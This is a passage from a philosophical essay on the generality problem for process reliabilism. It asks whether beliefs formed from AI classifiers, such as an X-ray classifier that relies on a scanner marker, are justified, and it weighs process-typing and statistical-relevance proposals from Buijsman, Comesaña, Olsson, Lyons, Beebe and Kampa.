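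The imaginary tree program was right in 80 of its 120 "maple" outputs and missed another 20 maples. Its success rate is 67% if we count only the "maple" outputs, and 57% (80 of 140) if we also count the misses. Counting misses can lead to strange results. Suppose a very cautious program outputs "maple" for only 10 of 100 maples and never for any other tree. Anyone who believes its "maple" outputs is right every time, yet counting the misses gives a success rate of 10%. Misses matter to someone who wants to find all the maples, but they are a poor reason to call the belief that this tree is a maple unjustified.

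For the restriction on inputs, Buijsman suggests a distance formula. His example comes from research on automated decisions such as loans. To compare two inputs *x* and *x′*, take the difference between them in each feature *k*, divide it by *m*ₖ, and add up the results:

distance = sum over all *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / *m*ₖ.

Here *m*ₖ is the median distance of the values of feature *k* from their median. Dividing by it keeps features with large numbers, such as income, from outweighing features with small ones, such as age. If *m*ₖ is 10 years for age and $20,000 for income, two applicants who differ by 5 years and $10,000 are at a distance of 5/10 + 10,000/20,000 = 1. The range would contain the plausible inputs within some chosen distance of the actual one.

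A very small range brings back the Single Case Problem. Lyons, who rejects local evaluation, imagines someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, since 2 + 2 is also 4, but for no other pair of positive whole numbers. If the range contained only that pair, the method would be perfectly reliable. Buijsman replies that the range must have some minimum size and that nobody may choose the range by looking at where the method succeeds. Even a range of the nine pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 3 would reduce the success rate to 11%.

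He accepts that the size of the district of façades will sometimes determine whether Athena's beliefs there are justified. If the district is large and varied enough to fill the range, her beliefs are unjustified, though she isn't to blame for them. If the district is small, the range also includes ordinary barns, and her beliefs are still justified.

### Which X-rays are similar?

Suppose an X-ray from hospital A has the marker, so the marker classifier outputs "diseased". As before, half of the patients have the disease. The output's reliability depends on which features other images must share with this one to count as similar.

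| What the similar images preserve | How often "diseased" is right |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's link between marker and disease | 95% |
| No link, so the marker varies independently of the disease | 50% |
| The same marker and almost the same lungs | 100% if the patient is diseased, 0% if healthy |

If we also count the diseased patients whom the classifier misses, as Buijsman requires, the first two figures become 90% and 33%. The third case shows that when the inputs are too similar, a justified belief can become indistinguishable from a true one. Images with nearly identical lungs will nearly all show the same state of health, so the classifier will usually be right about them only if it was right about the original image.

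Using a distance formula still leaves a choice among these options. In an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a marker of 30 by 30 pixels covers less than 0.1% of the image. If distance is the number of changed pixels, erasing the marker is a much smaller change than moving the patient slightly. If the formula divides by *m*ₖ, it fails when fewer than half of the images in a collection have the marker and the corner is otherwise always black, because *m*ₖ is zero there. Someone then has to add a rule for those pixels, and that rule will determine how much the marker counts.

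Buijsman limits the range to plausible changes, which might seem to help. He discusses young birds that recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak. He writes that we should test them with beaks of slightly different shapes and in different light, but not with spots of another colour, because their process uses red and a green spot isn't plausible.

These two reasons have different implications for the marker classifier. The first implies that we should keep the marker fixed, because the classifier's process uses it. That would protect every shortcut from the changes that expose it. The second implies that we may vary the marker, because X-rays without one are plausible.

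Buijsman's treatment of Fortuna suggests that reliability should cover all plausible inputs. He thinks her beliefs would probably be unjustified because a barn of another colour is only a small change from a yellow one. Yellow is also the feature her process uses, so he can't be holding that feature fixed. The difference must be that barns come in other colours, while the parents' spots don't. But all the barns in Fortuna's district are yellow, so to reach his verdict we have to judge plausibility by barns in general.

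The doctor at hospital A has a justified belief if we judge by that hospital alone, where the marker stays linked to the disease, but not if we apply the same standard to hospitals in general, where the marker can vary. Choosing between 95% and 50% therefore means choosing between hospital A and a wider class of hospitals, and the similarity measure was supposed to make that choice for us.

A more flexible notion of similarity wouldn't remove this difficulty. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) presents reliabilism in general as the view that justification depends on whether similar beliefs are, or would be, true. It uses a flexible notion of similarity to explain defeat, the loss of justification when someone acquires contrary evidence. This might explain why a doctor who learns about the marker should stop trusting the program. But the paper concedes that the flexible version gives too much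 justification to someone who learns excellent evidence for an otherwise unjustified belief and then ignores it. Each such adjustment fits similarity to verdicts we already hold, and a developer with different verdicts could adjust it differently.

Similarity is still useful once we have settled what may vary. It explains why we can infer little about a darker-skinned woman's photograph from results for lighter-skinned men, and it rules out the range that contains only 2 × 2. It also makes us consider the input itself, which overall accuracy figures leave out.

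### What "no accident" adds

The requirement that success be no accident does not seem to exclude the marker classifier at hospital A. Buijsman leaves a full account of the requirement for later work, but he suggests that a process is reliable by no accident when learning or natural selection has adjusted it to its inputs, and training adjusts a classifier in this way.

Grote and colleagues summarise his view slightly differently, as requiring a range large enough to ensure a non-accidental connection between input and output. But size alone can't ensure this, because the classifier could process a million images at hospital A, all with the same link between marker and disease, and the connection between input and output could still be accidental.

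Training does rule out flukes. A program with random, untrained settings that happened to follow the marker would be right 95% of the time at hospital A by accident. The actual classifier follows the marker because the marker predicted the disease in thousands of training images. So it passes the test at the hospital where it was trained, as the face-labelling programs do for lighter-skinned men, whose photographs made up most of their training data.

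This also makes Fortuna's case less decisive than it first appears. She formed her rule after seeing only one barn, so it could easily have been wrong. Suppose she had grown up in the district, inspected a thousand buildings, and learned from her mistakes that only the yellow ones were barns. Her success there would no longer be an accident in Buijsman's sense. Many people would call her beliefs about the district's barns justified, even though she would still fail to recognize a red barn outside it.

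Someone who wants to exclude the marker classifier could use a stricter notion of accident. The link between marker and disease at hospital A depends on a scanner policy, which a manager can change overnight. A success that depends on such an arrangement might count as accidental even if it has lasted for years. But applying this test means asking how often the classifier would be right under other policies, which widens the range again. Buijsman notes that we can read Henderson and Horgan's wide range as an attempt to explain when success isn't lucky, and he rejects it as too demanding because of Graham's birds. Their success also depends on an arrangement that could have been different. Beak colours usually change far more slowly than hospital policies, so a reliabilist could accept the birds and reject the classifier, but only after deciding how stable an arrangement has to be.

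## Does the way a belief is formed pick out one process type?

In arguing for a smaller range of inputs, Buijsman assumed that the relevant process type is broad, roughly "believing what this program outputs". A reliabilist could instead keep the range as it is and describe more exactly how the belief was formed. If the way a person forms a belief belongs to exactly one type, the facts determine the process type, which is half of the reference class, and nobody has to choose it.

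### Whose process?

When a doctor at hospital A believes that a patient is diseased, her belief results from a sequence of events that runs from an X-ray through a program to her brain. A reliabilist can take the belief-forming process to be only what happens in the doctor, only what happens in the program, or the whole sequence.

Goldman's theory points to the doctor because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, justification often comes from "a history of personal cognitive processes". Lyons discusses a strict version of this idea called process internalism, which holds that psychological processes lie wholly inside one person. He assumes it in the detailed version of his own theory, but his basic rule doesn't require it, and he allows that a process such as accepting testimony might span several people.

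Suppose a hospital runs two programs behind the same screen and sends each X-ray to one of them at random. One program is right 95% of the time and the other 50%. The doctor reads "diseased" or "healthy" and believes it in the same way each time, so if we count only her part, her process has a success rate of 72.5%. All her beliefs are then equally justified, which is odd because half of them come from a program that does no better than a coin toss.

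Computational reliabilism starts from the program. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, the program's reliability gives the user reasons to act on its outputs. But a user can form false beliefs from a reliable program's outputs. A doctor who misunderstood the display and believed the opposite of every output would be wrong 95% of the time with the better program. The whole sequence, including both program and user, is the best candidate, because a fault in either part lowers the share of true beliefs it produces. However, philosophers designed most of their rules for the human part, and Buijsman's survey applies those rules to people who use AI systems.

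### Typing by evidence and content

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type combines a belief's content with the evidence on which the person bases it. A belief that *p* based on evidence *E* is justified when believing *p* on the basis of *E* is reliable. In Smith's case, the type is roughly believing that a maple is nearby on the basis of a visual experience of maple-like leaves. Her shoes and the day of the week aren't part of the type, because she doesn't base her belief on them.

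The proposal shifts the difficulty to the basing problem, which is to explain what makes a belief rest on one piece of evidence and not another. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* reports that Comesaña expects a solution to the basing problem to solve the generality problem too. According to *Reliabilism, the generality problem, and the basing relation*, he holds that every adequate theory of justification needs the notion of basing, so he thinks reliabilists may use it.

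If a user sees only a program's output, that output is their evidence. Buijsman concludes that the type covers all inputs, since nothing in the user's evidence distinguishes an ordinary photograph from a strange one. He is right that the type includes both kinds of photograph, but Comesaña's rule also fixes the content of the belief, so the type is narrower than "believing what this program outputs". The imaginary tree program was right in 67% of the cases where it output "maple" and in about 98% of the others, and Comesaña's rule puts these two groups of cases in different types. The types would be narrower still if the user also saw a confidence score or knew where the hiker took the photograph.

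If the content is that photograph 17 shows a maple, beliefs with that content are either all true or all false, so the type is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The rule can work only if the content is "the photograph shows a maple", where "the photograph" can refer to a different photograph each time. Even then, some contents are always true. Conee and Feldman raise this difficulty for any type that leads to only one belief. Someone who believes a mathematical theorem for a terrible reason can't be wrong, so the type is perfectly reliable and the reason doesn't count against the belief.

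Lyons's deeper objection is that Comesaña's types include where a belief starts and where it ends, but not the process that leads from one to the other. He therefore classifies the view as indicator reliabilism, on which justification depends on how well a belief's grounds indicate that it is true. He illustrates how this differs from process reliabilism with Henry, who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. Looking like a barn is a poor indicator of being a barn there, so indicator reliabilism seems to make Henry's belief unjustified. Process reliabilism also counts the silos, tractors and sheds that Henry recognises by the same visual process, so the façades barely lower that process's success rate.

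### Typing by everyday words

A second approach is to identify the process type by the words people ordinarily use for ways of forming beliefs, such as "seeing" and "remembering". Conee and Feldman object that too many of these words fit any one process, such as Smith's look at the maple.

Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, treats this dispute as partly empirical. On his reading, Conee and Feldman predict that people will agree about whether a belief like Smith's is justified, but not about whether she formed it reliably unless someone first names a type. He suggests showing people about twenty short films in which someone forms a belief. One group would judge whether each belief is justified, and another whether the person acquired it reliably. Olsson expects agreement within each group and a close match between the two groups' judgments.

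Olsson's reason comes from research that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues published in 1976. People usually call a kitchen chair a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair. "Furniture" implies almost nothing about the object, "chair" implies legs, a seat and a back, and "kitchen chair" adds nothing to that. Rosch and her colleagues defined the basic level as the most inclusive level of categorization at which people would list a cluster of shared attributes. Olsson applies the same rule to belief. "Perceiving" suggests no particular attributes, whereas "seeing" suggests that the object was close, that nothing blocked the view and that the result is reliable enough for everyday purposes. So when Wilma looks at a tree in broad daylight, most people will think of her as seeing a tree, and "seeing" is the relevant type.

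Martin Jönsson's *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013) reports three experiments that tested parts of this idea. In two, participants supplied their own names for ways of forming beliefs, and the results supported the existence of a basic level. In the third, judgments about the reliability of the basic-level types were "very strongly correlated" with judgments about justification and knowledge. That is good evidence against the forecast that Olsson attributes to Conee and Feldman.

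It is weaker evidence about which beliefs are justified. Lyons points out that explaining what drives people's judgments of justification is different from explaining justification itself. The head of radiology, who wrongly assumed that the marker classifier finds disease in the lungs, would give matching verdicts on reliability and justification but could be wrong about both.

Goldman put another objection to Olsson in private correspondence. John sees Susan, but something partly blocks his view. His process is reliable if we classify it as seeing but unreliable if we classify it as occluded seeing. If the obstacle hides only her body and not her face, the process is also a case of insignificantly occluded seeing, which is reliable, so each added detail can reverse the verdict.

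Lyons quotes Olsson's rule for choosing among such categories, which selects the broadest category with the same rating, reliable or unreliable, as the narrowest category to which the process belongs. If "insignificantly occluded seeing" is the narrowest, John's type is "seeing". Lyons replies that unless something limits how narrow the categories can become, the narrowest one contains only John's single act of seeing, and his belief is justified if and only if it is true. With the marker classifier, the rating also changes as the category narrows. Believing a well-tested program may be reliable, believing it at hospital C is not, and believing it about the few patients at C whose markers happen to match their health is reliable again.

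It is also unclear which everyday word fits a person who relies on a program. Buijsman thinks people would probably say that she believes there is a cat in the picture because of what the AI told her, without mentioning the conditions in which the AI operates. This is a guess based on the verbs people use for other cases. They might equally say that she read it or looked it up, and then the process type would cover every program, newspaper and timetable. Olsson himself observes that reading in general is probably too unreliable for knowledge, while reading the local newspaper probably isn't.

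### Typing by algorithm and parameters

Lyons takes his process types from cognitive psychology, where researchers already argue about whether two abilities depend on the same process. They have evidence, for instance, that people use a different process to recognise faces than to recognise other objects, but nobody thinks that people use different processes to recognise ukuleles and candles.

According to Lyons, these are disputes about algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for turning inputs into outputs. A person or machine can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, by adding one number repeatedly, or by the column method taught at school. These are different algorithms, even though they give the same answers. To limit how finely algorithms can be divided, Lyons asks whether damage to the underlying mechanism could remove one ability and leave the other.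 If any injury that stopped a person from recognising dogs would also stop her from recognising cats, both abilities use one algorithm.

He then adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way. Examples are attention, mood, the contrast of the image on the retina and the number of stored templates for a category. Two beliefs come from the same relevant type if and only if they come from the same complete algorithm with the same parameter values. Smith's process type is something like visual recognition of natural objects with a certain contrast, image size and sharpness of eyesight. The window pane makes no difference unless it distorts what she sees.

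This is the most principled of the three rules, because psychologists distinguish process types for reasons unrelated to justification, but it has consequences that some reliabilists reject. A birdwatcher might use one algorithm for all birds and, without knowing it, be much better at identifying some species than others. Lyons holds that all her beliefs about birds are equally justified, since the species isn't a parameter. He would distinguish between her beliefs if she used seven features to recognise blue jays and only two to recognise crows, because the number of features is a general variable that affects how she processes what she sees.

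Buijsman argues that Lyons's rule also puts all uses of a program into one type, because the user takes the same mental steps each time. Whether a photograph resembles the training data can greatly affect the program's accuracy, but the user can't tell whether it does, so the resemblance doesn't affect her thinking and isn't a parameter. Only one rule in his survey, James Beebe's, splits the type by input, and it does so by adding statistical factors to the algorithm.

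All three rules support the part of this that Buijsman needs. If a doctor sees only the word "diseased", nothing in her thinking varies with the X-ray. But the rules don't agree that the process type is "believing this program".

| Rule | Likely type when a doctor believes the output "diseased" |
|---|---|
| Comesaña | Believing that a patient is diseased because this program outputs "diseased" |
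| Olsson and Jönsson | Whatever people would ordinarily call it, perhaps "reading" or "believing the computer" |
| Lyons, doctor only | Understanding and accepting a short written statement, with a certain level of trust and attention |
| Lyons, doctor and program | The same, together with the program's own algorithm |

If we consider only the doctor's part of the process, Lyons's type doesn't include the program. It would also cover her believing a typed note from a colleague, if she trusted the note as much. Buijsman includes the program's algorithm in the type, and he says this algorithm is the same for every input. But if the program's algorithm matters, a reliabilist has to ask whether the program uses one procedure or several, as Lyons does for a brain.

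### Typing a program by the features it uses

A user who saw the two horse classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied side by side might notice no difference. Yet the neural network recognised horses mainly by the horse and rider, while the other classifier often used the source tag. It is natural to call "classifying by the tag" and "classifying by the horse's shape" different processes.

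Alston's theory gives a reason to think so. He held that a person who forms a belief by perception carries out a function in the mathematical sense. Its inputs are the features of the experience that the person responds to, and its output is the belief. Many functions connect a given input to a given belief, but Alston thought that only one is psychologically real, in that the person actually uses it. Two people who look at the same maple use different functions if one responds to the leaves and the other to the bark. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, quotes Alston's comparison with natural kinds. You belong to countless classes, such as things weighing over ten pounds, but being human is fundamental to what you are in a way that the others are not. Alston thought each belief-forming process also had something like a natural kind.

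Experiments can show which features a classifier uses. Cutting out the tag changed one classifier's output and left the other's almost unchanged, and that difference doesn't depend on which classifier was more accurate. A type based on features is therefore principled in Conee and Feldman's sense. For horse pictures without a tag, the tag-using classifier had to rely on other things, such as the rider or the hurdles. Its beliefs about tagged and untagged pictures would then belong to different types, even though they came from the same program, and the tag's failings wouldn't count against a belief about an untagged picture.

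Lyons's damage test may separate the routes even though, as Buijsman could point out, the program performs the same arithmetic on every picture. If programmers could remove the classifier's response to the tag and it still recognised horses by the hurdles, there would be a case for two algorithms. If every such change destroyed both abilities, there would be only one algorithm. Programmers can try this on a copy of the program, whereas psychologists can't deliberately injure a person to run the test.

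Conee and Feldman accept that people respond to some features and not others, but deny that this leaves only one function. Suppose Smith responds to the shape of the leaves. One function maps that exact shape to the belief that a maple is nearby. A broader one maps similar shapes to the same belief, and a still broader one maps many shapes to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms. Her tendency to respond as she did is part of each of these broader tendencies, and she exercises all of them in a single act of recognition.

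They compare this with boiling a pot of water at sea level. The event is a case of bringing water to a boil at sea-level pressure, bringing water to a boil, and bringing a liquid to a boil. Each description corresponds to a function a physicist could write down, and all of them are physically real.

The tag fits this pattern. One function maps this exact tag to "horse". Another maps any similar tag to "horse", whether the picture is upright or wide. A third maps any cue that was common in one class of training pictures to that class's label. A single output is an instance of all three functions, which can have very different success rates.

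A reliabilist might choose the function that best explains the output. Conee and Feldman reply that how good an explanation is depends on its use. A developer repairing the classifier needs to know about the exact tag, while one choosing a training method needs to know that training rewards any cue of that kind.

Further tests on the same kind of material don't settle the matter either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition to language models. Any finite list of correct sums also fits rules that depart from addition for larger numbers, just as Goodman's observed emeralds fit more than one rule. Editing the inputs rules out some candidates. If the output changes when the tag disappears, the classifier isn't going by the hurdles in that picture. But all three functions described above, the narrow,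 the broader and the broadest, predict that change, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

### The numerologist and the elm

Alston also suggested that the functions are maximally specific, so that any difference in the input that affects the process makes a different function. Conee and Feldman restate this as the rule that the relevant type includes all and only the processes that share the same causally active features, from the experience through to the belief. This rule picks out one type for each token, but they argue against it with an example about an elm.

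Smith and Jones both look at a leaf with tiny notches around its edge and come to believe that an elm is present. The number of notches is distinctive, and in ordinary circumstances only an elm would look like that. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones believes in a numerology of trees and has made up the idea that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches, divides by six, which he calls his "tree number", and gets nine.

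Smith's and Jones's maximally specific types both require the sight of a leaf with 54 notches. Since only elms present that sight, any process that begins with it and ends in the belief "elm" always produces a true belief, even though different things happen in Smith's and Jones's heads in between. If reliabilism uses maximally specific types, it therefore has to count both beliefs as justified. Conee and Feldman object that process reliabilism should be sensitive to this difference between a person whose method is generally reliable and one whose method is not. They conclude that reliabilists need much broader types.

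A shortcut works in much the same way. In the horse pictures, the source tag played the role of the notches. It was distinctive of horses in that collection, so a process type that leads from the tag to "horse" would have an excellent record there, even though the tag has nothing to do with being a horse. Checking the classifier only on tagged pictures from that collection would reveal no fault, just as checking Jones only on elms would reveal none.

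An important difference is that elms have these notches wherever they grow, so Jones would be right about elms in another country too. His method fails on other trees. If he has invented numbers for ten species and only the one for elms works, he will be right about one tree in ten on a walk past equal numbers of each. The tag belongs to a collection of photographs, so a classifier that relies on it can fail even on horses when the pictures come from somewhere else.

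A critic therefore has to broaden the process type to show that Jones is unreliable. This doesn't work for the marker classifier at hospital A, because it has only two outputs and each is right 95% of the time, so the critic has to widen the range instead.

Like Fortuna's belief about yellow barns, Jones's belief would seem much better justified if he had tested his rule on hundreds of examples. Maximally specific types can't explain that improvement, because they are already perfectly reliable without the tests.

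### One feature and three success rates

"Classifying by the marker" seems a sensible compromise between these extremes. It is broader than a type defined by the exact pixels of one marker and narrower than "believing this program", and it describes what the classifier does. But the classifier does this at all three imaginary hospitals, where it is right 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, so naming the feature settles the process type but not the range of cases over which to measure its reliability.

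If a rule types a process by how it works, a reliabilist can't use it to build the range into the type, as in "classifying by the marker where the marker goes with the disease". The link between marker and disease depends on a hospital's scanner policy, which has no part in how the classifier gets from an image to an output. When the new manager at hospital A changed the policy on 1 July, every step inside the program stayed the same. Lyons counts a variable as a parameter only if it affects processing, so the policy isn't one. Other rules of this kind also exclude the policy, because they deliberately leave out what surrounds the process, which is where hospitals A and C differ.

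Still, knowing which feature the classifier uses helps a great deal, because staff at a new hospital can then measure the shares of diseased and healthy patients whose images have the marker. If the classifier used cloudy patches in the lungs instead, they would measure the shares with those patches, which probably vary less between hospitals. Even when we know which shares to measure, their values depend on which patients we include.

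### Requiring several types to be reliable

Perhaps we shouldn't look for a single type. Mark Wunderlich suggested that every type a process belongs to contributes something to the belief's justification, but he didn't settle on a way to combine their success rates. A later and more definite proposal, multi-type evidential reliabilism, concerns the reliability needed for knowledge and starts from Comesaña's pairs of content and evidence. On this view, to know something, a person must use a process that is reliable both for the exact pair and for a nested series of broader pairs around it.

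A person might always recognise one particular shade of red but be hopeless at all other colours. When she judges that a barn is that shade, the exact pair is reliable. The broader pair, judging a thing's colour by how it looks, is not, so on this theory she does not know the barn's colour. The theory can treat the numerologist the same way, because Jones's narrow type is perfectly reliable but he is usually wrong when he judges species by counting notches. This is an advance on the single-type rules, because the theory can use the broad type to show that Jones's method is unreliable while keeping the narrow type that separates good recognition from bad.

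The marker classifier passes every test of this kind at hospital A, because its two outputs are equally trustworthy there, and fails them all at hospital C. Requiring more types to be reliable therefore doesn't help with a classifier whose success rate is uniform within each hospital.

The theory's treatment of another colour case shows how much depends on the range. Jim is good at identifying a shade of orange but bad at violet. His weakness can be harmless, but on a planet where 80% of things are violet it deprives him of knowledge, even when he is looking at something orange. Suppose he is right about 10% of violet things and 95% of everything else. Where 5% of things are violet, his success rate for colours in general is

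0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 95% = 91%,

and where 80% are violet it is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%.

Jim's eyes and his process types are the same in both places. The theory counts successes across the situations close to his actual one, and the mix of colours in those situations differs between the two places. Similarly, whether the doctor at hospital A has knowledge depends on whether a situation with a different scanner policy counts as close.

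The theory also doesn't yet specify what makes two pairs similar or how far out the circles go. Similarity might depend on context or on how alike the understanding behind two judgments is, or it might have no further explanation. Unless someone fixes the outer limit in advance, a developer could stop at the last circle in which the program does well.

### Process descriptions for language models

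Language models have even more candidate types, because people rarely use a model on its own. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) uses the term "arrangement" for a language model together with the prompts, records, tools and human or automatic checkers used for a particular task. One can describe the process by the model's training, its sources, its tools or how an institution handles its answers.

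How people describe a process affects what they expect of it. Suppose a system looks up medical documents and correctly answers questions about treatment guidelines. Users who describe the process as "answering medical questions" may trust it on a question that depends on a patient's current blood pressure, but the description "answering from retrieved records" gives them no reason to. Reynolds grants that a careful reliabilist can choose the second description, but he wants to fix the description before anyone sees which other kinds of question the system answers correctly. He proposes to do this by listing the routes through which facts can reach or correct an answer, and how those routes check one another.

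Reynolds suggests testing the idea with two sets of clinical questions, one that existing records can answer and one that requires a fresh measurement or observation. Access to records should mainly help with the first set, and a measuring tool should mainly help with the measurement questions in the second. It would count against the distinction between routes if access to records alone improved both equally. In a harder test, the list of routes must predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than a simpler model based only on which relevant information the arrangement receives. If it doesn't, he accepts that his account no longer solves the generality problem for such arrangements.

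This answers Conee and Feldman's complaint about the "suitable" horse better than most replies do, because a bad description can do worse than its rivals when tested. The experiment is only planned so far. Reynolds has run simulations to check that his analysis could detect an advantage if there were one, and he notes that simulated data can't show that real systems behave this way.

The approach does identify what is wrong with the marker classifier. Information about the scanner policy has no route to the output, so nothing in the program can correct for a new policy. A hospital that listed the routes in June could have predicted trouble before the manager changed the policy. But Reynolds requires people to declare the target, the task and what would count as failure before testing a description. If the declared task is to classify hospital A's patients under the June policy, the description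 "classifying by the marker" predicts 95% success and passes the test. If the task includes patients under other policies, the same description predicts failure for many of them.

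## Can a statistical rule choose the reference class?

Reynolds wants people to declare the task before they test a description of a process, so they must still decide which cases the task includes. Beebe (2004), in *The Generality Problem, Statistical Relevance and the Tri-Level Hypothesis*, proposed a rule that would use success rates to decide this instead. The rule starts with a type defined by how a mind or program works and narrows it whenever a narrower type has a different success rate. Outside conditions such as light and distance can help define the narrower types, so the rule could fix both the process type and the range of cases.

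### The broadest type that nothing divides

The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system describes the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. Beebe borrows the first two, requiring all the processes in the relevant type to solve the same problem by the same procedure. They must also run on the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same set of basic mental capacities, but their physical parts may differ.

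These conditions leave too many candidates. If looking at trees meets them, so does looking at trees on a Wednesday, because every case of the second is also a case of the first. To remove the surplus, Beebe borrows a test from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A factor *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* within a class *A* if and only if

P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*),

where P(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* among the members of *A*. Here the outcome is that the process produces a true belief. A class is homogeneous if no statistically relevant factor divides it, and the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one to which the process belongs.

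Suppose people who use Smith's procedure are right about 80% of trees overall, 90% of nearby trees and 97% of nearby trees in bright light. Distance and light are statistically relevant, so the rule narrows the type twice. If the rate for nearby trees in bright light is also 97% on Wednesdays, the day is irrelevant and the narrowing stops. Smith's type is then "looking at a nearby tree in bright light", which seems about right.

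The rule is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Smith's belief. Dividing the type separates good looks at trees from bad ones, and choosing the broadest homogeneous type is meant to stop the division before each type has only one member. Goldman listed the rule among four proposals that deserved special attention, but he wondered whether a homogeneous type always exists.

### Why the rule collapses

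Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that the rule fails even if such a type does exist. Their argument is short:

1. Take any type *T* whose success rate is strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Let *T*+ contain only the cases of *T* that produced true beliefs. Its success rate is 1.
3. This differs from the rate for *T*, so belonging to *T*+ is a statistically relevant factor, and *T* is not homogeneous.
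4. The cases in *T*+ solve the same problem in the same way as the rest of *T*, so the conditions about problem, procedure and architecture don't exclude *T*+.
5. The rule can therefore select only types with a success rate of 1 or 0. Every true belief gets a rate of 1 and every false belief a rate of 0.

Suppose people look at nearby trees in bright light 1,000 times and are right 970 times. The rule splits these looks into 970 successes and 30 failures. Smith's belief then counts as justified simply because it is true. So does the belief of a wishful thinker who is sure of winning the lottery and happens to win. A careful observer's belief would count as unjustified if it were one of the 30 mistakes, although Goldman's theory allows justified beliefs to be false.

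Banning *T*+ because its definition mentions truth wouldn't be enough. Lyons imagines a person who tries to multiply numbers by adding them. Over the nine pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 3, the factor "both numbers are 2", which doesn't mention truth, raises this person's success rate from 11% to 100%. The rule therefore puts that one sum in a perfectly reliable type and the other eight in a perfectly unreliable one.

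### Limiting the factors that may divide a type

Dutant and Olsson tried to rescue the rule by ignoring factors that make little difference. One version counts a factor only if it moves the success rate across the threshold for reliability. Suppose the threshold is 90%. A type with a success rate of 97% still contains some false beliefs, and putting them in a type of their own lowers their rate to 0%. Likewise, putting the true beliefs from a type with a rate of 80% in their own type raises their rate to 100%. So any type the rule selects for a belief is reliable if the belief is true and unreliable if it is false.

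Another version counts a factor only if it changes the success rate by some minimum amount, such as 20 percentage points. But separating the true beliefs from the false ones gives rates of 100% and 0%, and every success rate is at least 50 points away from at least one of those. This separation will therefore still divide the type for any minimum below 50 points.

Salmon's own theory contains a better restriction, which Beebe left out. It excludes *T*+ by allowing a factor to divide a class only if we can determine which cases have it without referring to the outcome. If we draw balls from an urn and the outcome of interest is a red ball, we may separate the draws made with the left hand, but not the draws of red balls.

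Dutant and Olsson answer with the example of Smith, who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a bad way to identify maples, but it works much better when maples are nearby, because Smith will call nearly all of them maples. The presence of maples is therefore statistically relevant, and the rule may assign Smith's belief to a reliable type. Someone might object that this factor refers to the outcome, but many others could replace it, such as the presence of maple DNA or the presence of maples a few seconds earlier.

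They trace the trouble to the aim of Salmon's theory, which was to find the probability of a single event given all the relevant facts settled before it. Applied to beliefs, the theory gives the probability that Smith will be right in these exact circumstances. That probability can be high because the circumstances are lucky, even if the method is poor.

They also consider allowing only natural kinds, the categories that appear in laws of nature. "Visual beliefs that turned out true" is probably not one. But psychology, neuroscience and chemistry classify the same event differently, and a class that combines their categories may not appear in any law.

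Dutant and Olsson also point out that the rule may not select a single type. Suppose a process goes wrong only when two helpful conditions are both missing. All the cases with the first condition form a perfectly reliable type, and so do all the cases with the second. A case with both conditions belongs to both types, and neither type contains the other. This is less damaging than the collapse, because a reliabilist gets the same verdict from both types as long as the rule lets each condition divide the other's class. The cases the two types share are then a subtype of each, and dividing a homogeneous type can't change its success rate, so both types must have the same rate.

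### The rule applied to the marker classifier

Suppose hospitals A, B and C send the marker classifier equal numbers of X-rays, and its success rates there are 95%, 50% and 5%. Its overall success rate is then 50%. The hospital is a statistically relevant factor because the success rate differs between hospitals, so the rule divides the cases by hospital. If the rule stopped there, each doctor's belief would be assigned the classifier's success rate at her own hospital.

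But the marker and the disease together divide each hospital's patients further. These are the groups among 1,000 patients at hospital A:

| Patients at hospital A | Number | Classifier's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with marker | 475 | 100% |
| Diseased, without marker | 25 | 0% |
| Healthy, with marker | 25 | 0% |
| Healthy, without marker | 475 | 100% |

The four groups have different sizes at hospitals B and C but the same success rates, so once we divide the patients this way, the hospital makes no further difference. The broadest homogeneous types are therefore "cases where the marker matches the disease" and "cases where it doesn't", each covering all three hospitals. A doctor at hospital C who believes one of the classifier's rare correct outputs gets the same perfect success rate as a doctor at hospital A.

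Neither the marker nor the disease alone divides hospital A's patients into groups with different accuracy. The classifier is correct for 95% of the patients with the marker and for 95% of those with the disease. Someone who tested the factors one at a time would conclude that the 95% type was homogeneous, because the split shows up only when the two are tested together.

Salmon's restriction would presumably exclude the disease as a factor, since that is what the doctor's belief is about, but it wouldn't exclude the result of a blood test. Suppose a test gives the correct result for 99% of diseased patients and 99% of healthy ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the marker. Among hospital A's patients with the marker, the output "diseased" is then correct for about 99.9% of those who would test positive and 16% of those who would test negative. This division is statistically relevant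 even if nobody has carried out the test, and a more accurate test would bring the two rates closer to 100% and 0%.

### Kampa's repair

Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, accepts the proof of collapse and limits the factors in another way. A subtype is admissible only if its problem, procedure and architecture, taken together, are narrower than those of the broader type. Suppose a type has five cases, three of which produced true beliefs. The three successes involved the same problem and procedure as the two failures, so they don't form an admissible subtype, and the type's success rate stays at 60%. The rule excludes dates and times for the same reason.

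On Kampa's account, outside conditions such as light and distance can divide a type when they change what reaches the observer, even if the observer follows the same procedure. Kampa argues that a problem is partly defined by its inputs. Someone who sees a duck in sunshine receives different visual inputs from someone who sees it in fog, so identifying a duck from a clear view is a narrower problem than identifying one from any view.

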